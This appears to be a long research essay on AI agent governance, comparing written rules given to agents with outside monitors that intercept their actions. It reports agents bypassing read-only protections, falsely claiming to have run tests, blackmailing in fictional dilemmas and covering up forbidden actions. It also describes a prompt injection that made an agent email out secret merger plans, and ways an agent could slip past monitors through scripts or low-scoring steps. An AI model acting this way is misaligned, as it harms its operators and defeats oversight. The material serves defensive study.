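Suppose a rule takes 50 tokens to state and a refusal message takes 250. If a failed attempt wastes nothing else, the rule is worth stating in every session only if agents would otherwise run into it in more than one session in five. If the attempt also wastes 4,750 tokens of work, that threshold falls to one session in a hundred.

This favours putting most rules in skills, which don't load in every session. It also suggests that a company should be careful with long rules. The full list of 205 permitted domains would take far more than 50 tokens. Telling the agent that the network is restricted and where to look up the list might be enough.

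Apart from its effect on token use, the rule may prevent a violation that the monitor would miss, but the agent may also follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows.

### Finding a permitted route

An agent can often choose between plans that need different permissions. To count the customers in one city, for example, it could download the whole customer table or ask the database for just the total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that this complicates the usual principle of giving software only the access it needs, because the access an agent needs depends on its plan. If a monitor refuses the download without explaining the rule, the agent has to guess which other plans the company would allow.

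Davidovich and colleagues' results show how well agents find permitted routes by themselves. For 50 of the 82 solvable tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy, and the agents' success rate hardly changed. For the other 32, the benchmark's solution failed and the researchers had to write a new one. The agents' success rate on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and their average cost rose to about 2.6 times its previous level.

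The agents therefore found a permitted solution in more than half of their attempts without knowing the policy. If informed agents can't do better under restrictions than agents with no restrictions, telling them the policy could raise success on these 32 tasks by at most 15.8 points.

In one task, agents had to install a statistics package for the programming language R. The main download sites weren't on the permitted list, and requests to them were refused in 31 of 36 trials. The agents tried other sites until they found the package in a permitted repository. Knowing the list would probably have shortened the search.

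A list of permitted sites might not have changed the result, however. The statistical answers were correct in all but two trials, yet every trial failed because each agent had installed the package where only its own script could find it. The benchmark required the package to work for other programs too. The agents needed to know more about installing software without administrator rights, which the list wouldn't have taught them.

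### Can the agent apply a rule it has read?

An agent can also misread a rule or fail to see that it applies. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested one such rule, which is easy to state. A simulated user gave the agent a project plan and then asked for its steps one at a time, in a mixed order, over 44 messages. Some messages mentioned a step the agent had already finished. The agent was supposed to confirm that the step was done, but agents often took the message as a new order and repeated the step.

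Zhang and colleagues then added a rule to the plan that the agent should perform each step only once unless the user ordered it again. They tested the plan with and without this rule on the same 32 simulated projects, counting a project as a success only if the agent made no mistakes. The rule helped more when DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned before each reply. Its successes rose from 16 to all 32 with reasoning, and from 4 to 11 without it.

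In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, the models often ignored the conditions that had to hold before an action could work. When they could check the current state first, they tended to act without checking. Different prompting methods didn't solve this, and the most expensive ones cost up to 20 to 30 times more without raising average success. The paper recommends validators that block actions whose conditions don't hold.

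An agent may understand a rule but lack the facts to apply it. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) built a benchmark in which tools return normal-looking data that omits the details that determine whether an action is allowed. For example, the deployment agent may know that critical services need human approval. If the service catalogue doesn't list payments as critical, the agent can follow its instructions carefully and still release the payments service without approval. To prevent this, the company has to give either the agent or a monitor access to the classification.

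### A fault or a rule?

When a command fails, an agent has to work out why. A request to a website might fail because the site is down, the request was badly formed, or the company forbids access. Trying again may be sensible if the site is down but is pointless if the company has blocked access.

Davidovich and colleagues counted denials under the strictest policy in the 2,051 trials with complete records. The network restriction stopped the agent at least once in 500 of these trials, which averaged 10.5 network denials each. The researchers estimate that about 62% of these denials came from repeated requests to a destination already blocked in the same trial. Some of these may have been automatic retries by installation software rather than decisions by the agent. Errors about read-only files or missing privileges, which look more final, led to no repeated attempts.

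Telling an agent its limits in advance doesn't always stop it from retrying blocked commands. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland describe adding a sandbox to the coding tool Cursor. The developers first changed the description of the agent's command-line tool to explain what the sandbox allowed and how to request more permissions. In tests, agents still often repeated a failed command without requesting more permissions. They recovered much better after the developers changed the error messages to name the restriction that had caused the failure. The account gives no figures for either change, but it suggests that agents may need a reminder when a command fails, even if they have already read the rule.

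*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) offers more direct evidence on whether a stated rule keeps agents from overstepping a restriction. Lim and Neo took 100 real sessions between people and a coding agent and cut each one off partway through. A model called the auditor then continued each session by playing the user and writing the results of tool calls, while the models being tested took over as the coding agent.

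In one scenario, the user asked the agent to change a file, and the agent's edit failed with a read-only error. Another model then judged whether the agent had tried to get around the protection. With no rule about read-only files, the three models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94% of the continuations.

Lim and Neo repeated the scenario from the same 100 starting points, but added a rule to the project's instructions that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't overstep in any of their 100 continuations. Kimi K3 still overstepped in 13.

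This strongly supports stating the rule, because the starting sessions and the scenario were the same in both versions. Without the rule, an agent could reasonably have thought the file's permissions were a mistake that the user would want it to fix. Most of the overstepping disappeared once the agent had a reason to interpret the error as a restriction.

Zero violations in 100 continuations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The auditor, the judge and one of the three models under test were all DeepSeek models, and the auditor invented the tool results. A person checked the judge's verdicts on ten of these continuations. Two transcripts were too unclear to decide, and the person agreed with the judge on the other eight. Lim and Neo measured only overstepping, so the comparison doesn't show whether the informed agents finished the task or saved any work.

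Stating the rule can also help a monitor that relies on a language model. In an example from *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the user's request left out the restriction that the agent should delete only that user's own files. The permission checker approved a deletion that it blocked once the request included the restriction. Across 132 actions, adding the missing rules reduced the rate of wrongful approvals from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer harmless actions.

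In an opinion piece for the IAPP, Juraj Mavračić makes a moral argument for telling agents their rules. Nobody would hold a person accountable for exceeding their authority if they had never learned its limits, and Mavračić thinks AI agents deserve the same standard. The comparison with people is limited, because holding an agent accountable achieves little in itself and the company remains responsible for what its agent does.

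In practice, if an agent gets around a file's protection and no rule forbids it, the company can't tell whether the agent misunderstood the error or disregarded a limit. If the agent had the rule, it is much less likely that it simply didn't know. Kimi K3's 13 violations with the rule in place are therefore more worrying than any 13 that occurred without it, and just writing the rule down is unlikely to fix them.

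### Could disclosure help an agent that means to evade?

An agent that intends to break the rules might use what it knows about them to avoid detection. Lim and Neo don't settle this, because they studied agents that overstep while trying to do what the user wants, which they distinguish from scheming. All three models they studied overstepped far less after reading the rule, but an agent pursuing its own goal might not.

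How much disclosure helps an agent evade a monitor depends on what the company discloses. If the monitor checks the time of every deployment call, knowing the hours when deployments are allowed doesn't help the agent get past it. But knowing which phrases a classifier looks for, or which score triggers a block, could help a great deal. A company can usually tell the agent the rule without explaining how the monitor detects violations.

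Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor don't include secrecy. If a monitor works only while the agent doesn't know the rules, the agent could get past it by trial and error.

### Duties that a refusal can't teach

Some rules require an action instead of forbidding one. An agent may have to delete a temporary copy of a password after using it or tell the owning team about a release. A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions has trouble enforcing these rules, because an agent that forgets to notify the team never proposes an action the monitor could refuse.

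*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) connects this to an older computer science result showing that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose violation happens at a definite step and can't be undone, such as "Never deploy outside the change window." "Notify the team" isn't a safety property if it has no deadline, because the agent could always do it later.

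A company can get around some of this. It can make the duty a condition of a later step, for example by having the monitor keep the task open until the agent has sent the notification. It can also use a more powerful monitor that inserts its own actions, or have the deployment system send the notification automatically. If the deployment system sends it, the agent doesn't need to know about the duty.

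Agents seem to miss duties often. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of any security failures in runs where coding agents produced working code. With GLM-5.3, the agent left a safety duty undone in 56.9% of these runs and took a forbidden action in 30.0%. The figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were 45.6% and 33.5%. In one run, the agent added a "remember me" option to a login page but didn't make the server reject expired sessions.

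A language model assigned these labels. Many of the duties were also good programming practice, so the figures may not apply to company rules such as notifying a team.

Models that check an agent's work often miss these gaps too. Feng and colleagues tested 14 existing models on 240 recorded runs, half of which had at least one duty left undone. The best model found 49% of the undone duties. Three models trained specifically as guards found at most 5.6%, perhaps because their training focused on forbidden actions.

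Telling the agent about its unfinished duties helps somewhat. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model to list these duties and gave the list to the agent when it was about to finish a task, so it could continue working. The share of 186 tasks that the agent completed both correctly and safely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, or from about 12 tasks to 28. This supports giving agents the information, but it doesn't show that they need it in advance, because they received it only at the end.

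An agent can still miss steps it should complete after a monitor has stopped most forbidden actions, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows. The monitor was a gate that blocked steps the agent wasn't allowed to perform and issued an instruction when it should perform a permitted one. In ten sets of tests with the model Qwen3-235B, the agent missed 68 steps it should have completed. The gate had wrongly blocked 35 of them, the agent entered the wrong reference code in 16, and it declined the other 17 even though the gate had instructed it to perform them.

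In some designs, an outside component lists the actions the agent still has to take. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), the agent, an in-car assistant, first drafts its actions. A policy engine works out what state the car would be in afterwards and lists any further actions the rules require, such as closing two windows. Because the engine supplies these actions, the agent doesn't have to remember the policy. It adds them to its draft, and the engine approves the revised draft.

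Joshi and colleagues attach the duty to a permission. In their example, an agent may install software on a company computer only if it accepts a duty to notify the company's head of information security. The monitor allows the installation and includes the duty in the result it returns to the agent. The researchers know of no policy engine in commercial use that does this, and the policy language Rego has no built-in way to express such a duty.

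So an agent can learn about a duty from a monitor, as long as the monitor can do more than refuse. But under both designs, the agent learns about the duty only after it has drafted or carried out an action. That is early enough to send a notification, but too late for a duty that requires preparation. For example, if a company wants a record of a service's response times from before each release, an agent that learns this only after deploying can no longer make one.

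## Will an agent keep a rule it has been given?

The case for interception starts from the doubt that an agent will always follow a rule it knows. A written rule is advisory, so the agent can overlook or misapply it. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent can try to persuade it to break the rule. If the rule depends on earlier steps, the agent has to rely on its own view of what happened.

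*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) argues that interception also makes safety rules easier to maintain in robots controlled by AI agents. Developers often scatter these rules across prompts, the agent's own program and the controllers for particular tasks, where they are hard to audit or adapt to a new setting. The paper proposes separating cognition from governance, so that the agent chooses what to attempt and a layer outside it determines what may run. An operator can then inspect, test and change that layer without changing the model. For example, a movement that is fine in simulation may need a person's approval when the robot works near people, so the operator would give the layer different rules for that setting.

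The same argument applies to software agents. Engineers at Yahoo kept using old copies of skills after the rules had changed. If a company keeps its change window in one central monitor, it can update the hours once for every agent whose calls pass through that monitor.

Qin and colleagues also prove that no command can reach the robot without passing the checks, but the proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only from the governance layer. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Other systems that check actions beforehand did about as well, so this result supports checking in general more than this particular design. The trials also didn't measure how much easier the rules became to audit or update.

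### Does the wording of a rule matter?

Agents sometimes fail to follow a rule even when nobody wants them to break it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added one rule to the context files of 86 coding tasks. The agent had to put a short marker comment under the first line of every Python function it added or changed, so a program could easily check compliance.

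The researchers wrote the rule in four ways: a direct instruction, the same instruction with a reason, a conditional ("If you add or modify…") and a ban on leaving the comment out. They ran each version three times per task with four models. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which every function the agent touched carried the comment.

| Model | Direct instruction | Instruction with a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
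|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

This is a strict standard. An agent that included the comment for 92% of functions and changed three functions in each session would pass only about 78% of its sessions. Even so, the best model missed at least one comment in more than a fifth of its sessions, although the rule was simple and nothing in the task conflicted with it.

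The three models for which wording made a significant difference all followed the conditional version less often than either form of direct instruction. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional is easier to overlook because the agent first has to notice that the condition applies. Giving a reason had no consistent effect. It made no difference to Opus 5's compliance, lowered Sonnet 5's and raised gpt-oss-120b's. The two open models ran in different software from the Claude models, which may partly explain their low scores.

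An earlier study by McMillan, which Tsuchida and colleagues cite, found that the length of the file, the rule's position in it and the presence of conflicting rules did not affect compliance. A company might therefore improve compliance more by rewording a rule than by moving it.

The change window is naturally a conditional rule, and the sample deployment skill has the agent abort if the window is closed. An author could instead directly instruct the agent to check the calendar before every deployment. The experiment used only one rule and one sentence for each style, so it can't show that this would help, but the change would take almost no effort.

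A company that needed the comments could also have a monitor reject any commit in which a changed function has no comment. This would work with all four models and all four wordings, although the weaker models might need many attempts.

### A written policy compared with an outside guard

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared giving an agent its policy to read with having a guard check the calls of an agent that hadn't read it. The researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, used simulated business software that they could reset after each run. They wrote templates for ten families of rules, including limits on amounts, bans on opening other people's records, and hours when an operation may not run. Filling in a template produces a specific rule, such as a limit of $500 per transfer, and code to check it.

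Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote user requests meant to lead to either a forbidden or a permitted action. Claude Sonnet 5 received each request without the policy and proposed tool calls, which the researchers ran in the simulation. They kept the cases that the checking code could decide and had a person review the labels.

The main test has 535 threat episodes, which contain a violation, and 535 benign ones. A second test has 152 of each, from scenario groups that weren't in the guard's training data. Every violation uses a tool that the policy allows, so a list of permitted tools would stop none of them. The agent or guard has to consider details such as the amount of a transfer.

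The table shows how often a violating call ran in the threat episodes, and how often the system rejected something in the benign ones.

| System | Violations, main test | Benign rejections, main test | Violations, second test | Benign rejections, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 without the policy | 98.50% | 0.00% | 99.34% | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt | 14.77% | 8.79% | 13.16% | 9.21% |
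| Guard trained by Shang and colleagues | 8.22% | 7.48% | 7.89% | 5.92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.47% | 5.23% | 14.47% | 6.58% |
| Clef-Flash as guard | 13.46% | 12.15% | 10.53% | 13.16% |
| Phi-4 as guard | 14.95% | 28.41% | 17.11% | 31.58% |
| GPT-6-luna as guard | 16.64% | 15.14% | 13.82% | 19.08% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, before training | 19.63% | 3.55% | 17.11% | 1.97% |
| PolicyGuard-4B as guard | 32.52% | 2.80% | 28.29% | 0.66% |

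The 98.5% figure was almost certain to be high, because the researchers built the threat episodes from violating calls that an agent had made without knowing the policy. The drop to 14.77% is more informative. Telling the agent its policy was alone enough to prevent most of the violations, which is good evidence for governance by design. But violating calls still ran in 79 of the 535 threat episodes.

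With the trained guard, violating calls ran in 44 episodes, and the guard also rejected slightly fewer benign requests than the informed agent did. But Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the two setups aren't equivalent. An informed agent can change its plan, for example by offering to send $500 when a user requests a transfer of $700. The guard could only judge a fixed list of calls from an agent that had never seen the policy. The study also didn't measure whether either system finished the benign tasks.

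The experiment also doesn't test an informed agent with a guard behind it, which is the setup most companies would want. If the trained guard missed the informed agent's violations at the same rate, violating calls would run in about 1.2% of threat episodes (0.1477 × 0.0822). The real figure could be much higher, because a guard may miss the same cases that an informed agent gets wrong.

A guard outside the agent can still be inaccurate. Of the six guards without this training, four let more violations run than the informed agent did in the main test, and five did in the second test. Phi-4 also blocked more than a quarter of the benign episodes. A company that replaced its written policy with one of these guards could easily end up worse off.

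Training took ten rounds. In each round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new requests using strategies that had produced violations before, and the current guard classified the resulting calls. The researchers then trained the guard on equal numbers of violating and compliant calls, including some it had misclassified. Over the ten rounds, the violation rate in the main test fell from 19.63% to 8.22%, while benign rejections rose from 3.55% to 7.48%.

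New strategies joined the collection when they proved useful in training. When the researchers kept the original collection throughout, the guard finished with a violation rate of 10.84%. The new strategies helped mostly by getting the guard to block calls that the version without them had only flagged for verification, which didn't stop the calls. If every flagged call had counted as blocked, the final guard's violation rate would have been 2.99%, but it would have rejected 12.52% of benign requests.

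The guard did less well on other data, a set of 114 recorded runs from systems with several agents. It let violations through in 18.75% of the runs that contained any, and it blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 compliant runs. These runs averaged about 15 calls each, so the guard had many chances to raise a false alarm.

Each rule in the ten families applies to a single call, and the researchers had code that could check them. They didn't compare the guard with a complete set of such checks. For a $500 limit, a company would do better to compare the amount with the limit in code. Shang and colleagues intend their guard for policies that nobody has turned into code.

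### When text argues against the rule

A planted instruction can distract an agent from a rule or give it a reason to think the rule no longer applies. In an experiment reported in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to summarise a document about another company. The document contained a fake system update announcing a mandatory audit and instructing the agent to send secret merger plans to an outside address that the head of information security had supposedly approved.

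The agent's prompt told it not to send out confidential data, but it sent the plans in all five trials. The researchers repeated the experiment with FORGE, their monitor, using three different sets of rules. No data left the company in any of the 15 trials, and the agent completed a harmless email task every time. The experiment was small and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so the five failures don't indicate how often a current model would break the rule. But the monitor didn't rely on the agent recognizing that the audit was fake, since the agent still tried to email the outside address in most of the trials with the monitor.

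Palumbo and colleagues also ran a larger test using GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. When the only defence was to repeat the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE reduced that to 0.9%, which includes some attempts that the monitor blocked but the benchmark still counted.

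That protection reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there were no attacks, from 83.7% with the simple defence alone to 62.5% with the monitor added. A stricter set of rules, which blocked nearly all consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted text, lowered it further, to 33.2%. A company could reasonably accept a drop this large for an agent that handles payments but not for one that books meeting rooms.

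An ordinary customer may also argue against a rule. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to pose as customers of a flight-booking agent and find ways to make it break its policies. The model's messages had to resemble a real customer's. The model got the agent to break more than half of its 20 policies, while randomly chosen requests exposed very few violations. The agent ran on a fairly small open model, and a stronger one might resist better. Still, an agent that follows its rules with typical customers may break them when someone is looking for a weakness.

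The deployment agent could encounter the same kind of argument. For example, someone might add a code comment claiming that the operations team has suspended the change window for this release. The agent would have to decide whether to believe the comment, but the comment would not affect a monitor that only compares the clock with the permitted hours.

### Who keeps the record?

Applying a rule about earlier steps requires a record of those steps, as the formal model by Kaptein and colleagues makes explicit. An agent that applies such a rule by itself has to rely on its context window, where a planted instruction or its own mistaken summary may mislead it.

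In FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues keep the record outside the agent, as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and a link means that one event may have influenced another. When the agent proposes an email, the monitor follows the links backwards to find what the email depends on. It blocks an email to an outside address if the email depends, directly or indirectly, on both untrusted input and sensitive data.

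When several agents work at once, the links can show more than a chronological list. One agent may have read a confidential file a minute before another sent an email, but this matters only if something from the file could have reached the second agent. FORGE may link steps that had no real influence on each other, because it treats everything in an agent's message history as a possible influence on its next step.

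A record outside the agent also makes it harder for the agent to claim work it hasn't done, as some agents did when they reported passing tests they had never run. In one demonstration, Palumbo and colleagues connected FORGE to a coding assistant and set it to block the assistant from publishing code until a security scan had passed. The monitor looked for the scanner's own result, so the agent couldn't get past it by saying that the scan had passed. The scan also had to come after the latest edits. When the agent tried to publish code with a serious database vulnerability, the monitor blocked it. The agent then ran the scan, fixed the code and tried again.

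The researchers guarantee that FORGE will block any action the policy forbids, as long as it intercepts every relevant action and its record is accurate. The policy can also be wrong. FORGE can use a language model to translate written rules into Datalog, the logical language its policies use, but the translation isn't guaranteed to be correct, so a person has to check it.

### Adding a monitor to a written policy

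For a company that plans to use both approaches, the most useful comparison is between an agent with only a written policy and the same agent with a monitor added. Palumbo and colleagues made this comparison on τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark set at an airline and an online shop. The agents handle cancellations, refunds and exchanges under hundreds of lines of written rules, while another model plays the customer.

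Three models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, attempted each of the 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks four times with the monitor and four times without. Every agent had the full written policy.

| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with the monitor | 600 | 1,368 |
| Trials in which it refused at least one action | 68 (11.3%) | 131 (9.6%) |
| Trials that succeeded despite a refusal | 52 of 68 | 108 of 131 |
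| Task success without the monitor | 74.7% | 86.3% |
| Task success with the monitor | 81.5% | 87.4% |

In about one in ten trials, an agent that had been given the rules attempted an action that the monitor blocked. Agents tried to cancel tickets that didn't qualify, add bags the customer hadn't requested, or change orders without confirmation.

The monitor didn't make the agents less successful overall, and it helped considerably on the airline tasks. The gain came from the combinations of task and model in which the monitor had refused something, where the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. The rate stayed at 84.8% for the rest. The monitor explained its refusals, which gave the agent a chance to correct its mistake before it affected the booking. The effect varied by model. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

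These figures don't measure how often agents without the monitor broke the rules. The benchmark mainly checks whether the customer's booking or order ends up in the right state, and an agent can break a rule and still reach that state. Palumbo and colleagues checked the shop trials without the monitor for one kind of violation. In 17 of the 1,368 trials, the agent looked up products before it had verified the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials still received full marks. A company that monitors only the results of its agents' work would miss these violations.

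The written policies told agents to make only one tool call at a time, but the researchers hadn't included this rule in the monitor, which created an accidental test. At the airline, agents broke the rule in 34.5% of tool-using turns without a monitor and 34.0% with one. At the shop, the figures were 20.6% and 20.4%. The violations were probably harmless, and models may be in the habit of sending several calls together. But the results suggest that a monitor stops violations of the rules it contains without making an agent more obedient in general.

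The researchers found a similar result with a group of agents that answers questions about the safety of medicines. The agents needed approval before consulting a US Food and Drug Administration database. With instructions alone, they consulted it 40 times without approval in 15 trials. With the monitor, they also tried 40 times without approval, but the monitor blocked every attempt and sent instructions for requesting approval. The agents answered every question correctly both with and without the monitor. The monitored trials took about 13% longer, mostly because of the refusals and second attempts.

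### Rules that come from training

Training affects how a model behaves when a rule conflicts with its goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which Claude could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced similar dilemmas and behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%.

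However, training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test results but not those of separate audits that covered other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

A different kind of training carried over better. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which Claude advised a user with an ethical problem. Claude faced no dilemma itself and used no tools, yet the training produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced better results in a broader assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, helped too. In another experiment, these documents and stories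 about AIs that behave well together reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each model on documents about a different statement of its intended values, then gave all the models identical examples of good behaviour. The models adopted different values. Examples of a model following a rule may therefore not determine what it learns from them, and a developer may need to teach the reasons too.

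Lindsey (2026), who leads work at Anthropic on how models function internally, is more cautious about what training can achieve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that training meant to align a model often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

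The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found methods that generalise as well as methods that don't. But a company that uses a model can't easily tell which kind of training produced the good behaviour it sees. An agent that always respected a restriction during testing may have learned to respect restrictions, or only to behave well in situations that resemble the test.

### Will better models make this unnecessary?

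One objection to the case for interception is that models are getting better at following rules, and the evidence partly supports it. In the experiment on wording, Claude Opus 5 did better than the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 with every version of the rule. The difference was small for the direct instruction (78.0% against 71.6%) but large for the prohibition (70.7% against 17.3%), so the rule's wording affected the stronger model less. Two of the three models in Lim and Neo's audit never overstepped after reading the rule about read-only files.

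But models of similar strength can differ a lot. FORGE rejected at least one of Gemini's actions in 2 of the 50 airline tasks, compared with 12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 19 for GPT-5.2. A company can't assume that any strong model will follow its rules, and it may need to test again each time it changes models. All these figures also come from particular rules and tests, so no one can extrapolate from them to the next generation of models.

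Even a much lower rate can be too high for an agent that acts often. If an agent breaks a rule with probability *p* each time the rule applies, and the violations are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* occasions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An agent that breaks a rule on average once per 1,000 occasions has about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 occasions. If the rule applied to a company's agents 50 times a day, they would break it about once every 20 days on average. In practice, violations may cluster, because whatever misled one agent can mislead many copies of it on the same day.

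A low rate is also hard to prove. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that the agent breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 occasions, a company would need about 30,000 clean tests, and even those would be weak evidence about situations they didn't include. A script that compares the time with the change window is much easier to test, because a few times on either side of 09:00 and 16:00, plus a weekend, cover most of what can go wrong in the comparison itself.

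This advantage belongs mainly to rules that code can check. A guard that relies on a language model also makes errors, so the same arithmetic applies to it. The trained guard in AgentPolicyForge let violations through in 8.22% of threat episodes, a rate that would be far too high if the guard were a bank's only protection against improper transfers.

How rarely an agent must break a rule depends on the damage a violation would do. If a coding agent indents a line wrongly once in a hundred times, someone can correct it in seconds, and a written instruction is probably enough. A release outside the change window is more serious, but the engineer on duty can usually roll it back. If the agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, nobody can restore it, so a company relying on a written rule would have to be confident that the agent would never break it.

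## What does a monitor miss, and what does it wrongly block?

A monitor can fail by letting a forbidden action run or by stopping a permitted one. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) turns these failures into two requirements, which are hard to meet together. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it does not change behaviour that already obeys the policy.

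### Actions that never reach the monitor

Kaptein and colleagues call it "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant" that every action passes through the monitor. An agent that writes code can escape the check without leaving its approved tools. Suppose the deployment agent is allowed to run scripts, and the monitor treats each run as one step. A script could read a customer table and send a summary to an outside address, but the monitor would evaluate only "run script". Kaptein and colleagues suggest a sandbox that takes each request the script makes to the operating system and submits it for a separate check, though they say nobody has yet worked out how to connect such a sandbox to a policy engine.

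More detailed checks can also lose information. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that the monitor position that covers the most actions reveals the least about what those actions mean.

A monitor can also miss a leak when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent might summarise a confidential document for the first, which then emails the summary to a customer. If only the second agent's record mentions the document, the first agent's path looks harmless. Kaptein and colleagues recommend passing back at least the highest sensitivity of the data the second agent read, along with any information barriers it touched.

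The best way to address these problems is to put the check at the system that needs protection. If the payments deployment system accepts requests only from the monitor, it will reject requests that come directly from a script, a second agent or a forgotten command-line tool. The company doesn't have to list every route in advance, but it must repeat the work for each system it wants to protect. That is realistic for a few critical systems but probably not for every file and website an agent can reach.

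Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't plan around the monitor. In March 2026 they considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of the time, but fragile. It looks weaker since October, when NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance telling organisations to expect agents to exploit flaws in their controls. If the monitor uses a graduated risk score, such an agent could reach a forbidden result through steps that each score below the threshold. Carefully written yes-or-no rules leave less room for this. For example, a limit of $500 per transfer doesn't prevent two transfers of $400, but a limit on the daily total can.

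### One policy at four checkpoints

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests whether the same policy has the same effect when a company attaches monitors in several places. The test used Oathpost, a monitor that Shaw built. Oathpost has one central decision service, which four kinds of checkpoint can consult: a wrapper in the agent's code, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the network and a hook in a coding agent.

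Shaw used 1,540 simulated requests. Oathpost's own tests supplied 180, and a program generated the other 1,360, many with unusual values that software might handle inconsistently. For every request that a checkpoint other than the wrapper could carry, Shaw compared that checkpoint's decision and its verdict on each rule with the wrapper's, and checked that the audit log held exactly one matching record.

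| Checkpoint | Requests compared | Different results | No decision | Requests it couldn't carry | Of these, due only to the test set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 345 | 0 | 0 | 1,195 | 878 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 0 | 367 | 0 |
| Coding-agent hook | 347 | 0 | 5 | 1,188 | 857 |

The results matched in all 1,865 comparisons. Five requests received no decision at the hook because a preliminary check there wrongly rejected a rare kind of valid input before the hook consulted the decision service. The policy forbade all five requests, and the other checkpoints denied them.

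In a fail-closed session, the hook then refused the call but recorded no decision. In a fail-open session, where calls may proceed if no decision is available, it left the call to the coding agent's own permission system and only counted a gap in the evidence. Oathpost defaulted to fail-open, even for policies it was supposed to enforce.

Shaw advises operators to change that default. Kaptein and colleagues likewise consider fail-closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires a guarantee. But failing closed leads to over-blocking. An outage in the decision service would stop every agent that depends on it, and a defect like the one in the hook would block calls that the policy allows.

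The requests that a checkpoint couldn't carry may matter more in practice. They made up 77% of requests at the hook. Most of them resulted from how Shaw's tests ran the system. For instance, the tests didn't configure the gateway to report where a call was going, but a company could easily make the same omission. When Oathpost applies a rule about destinations to a call with no reported destination, it marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the call. A policy's list of approved destinations could therefore have no effect at that gateway, although someone could discover this by reading the audit records.

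The change window could fail in the same way. If the rule covers only live services and a checkpoint doesn't report which service a deployment targets, the monitor might let the release through at 18:30.

Comparing decisions won't always reveal such a gap. In one test, Shaw removed the details from 217 requests before they reached the decision service. The comparison found nothing wrong in 97 cases, because the current policy didn't depend on the missing details. The fault would have done harm only after somebody added a rule that depended on them. Shaw found these cases by comparing what each checkpoint sent with what the agent had requested, a check other companies could copy.

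Oathpost also guards against mistakes in the decision service. Two separately written policy engines evaluate each request, and the service makes no decision if they disagree about which rules the request breaks. Shaw made 350 small changes to the engines' code, of which 343 produced a result. About 66% of those made the engines disagree on at least one request, but 25% passed every test. Some of the changes that passed made no difference to behaviour, but others may be real faults. A mistake in code that both engines share can also make them give the same wrong answer.

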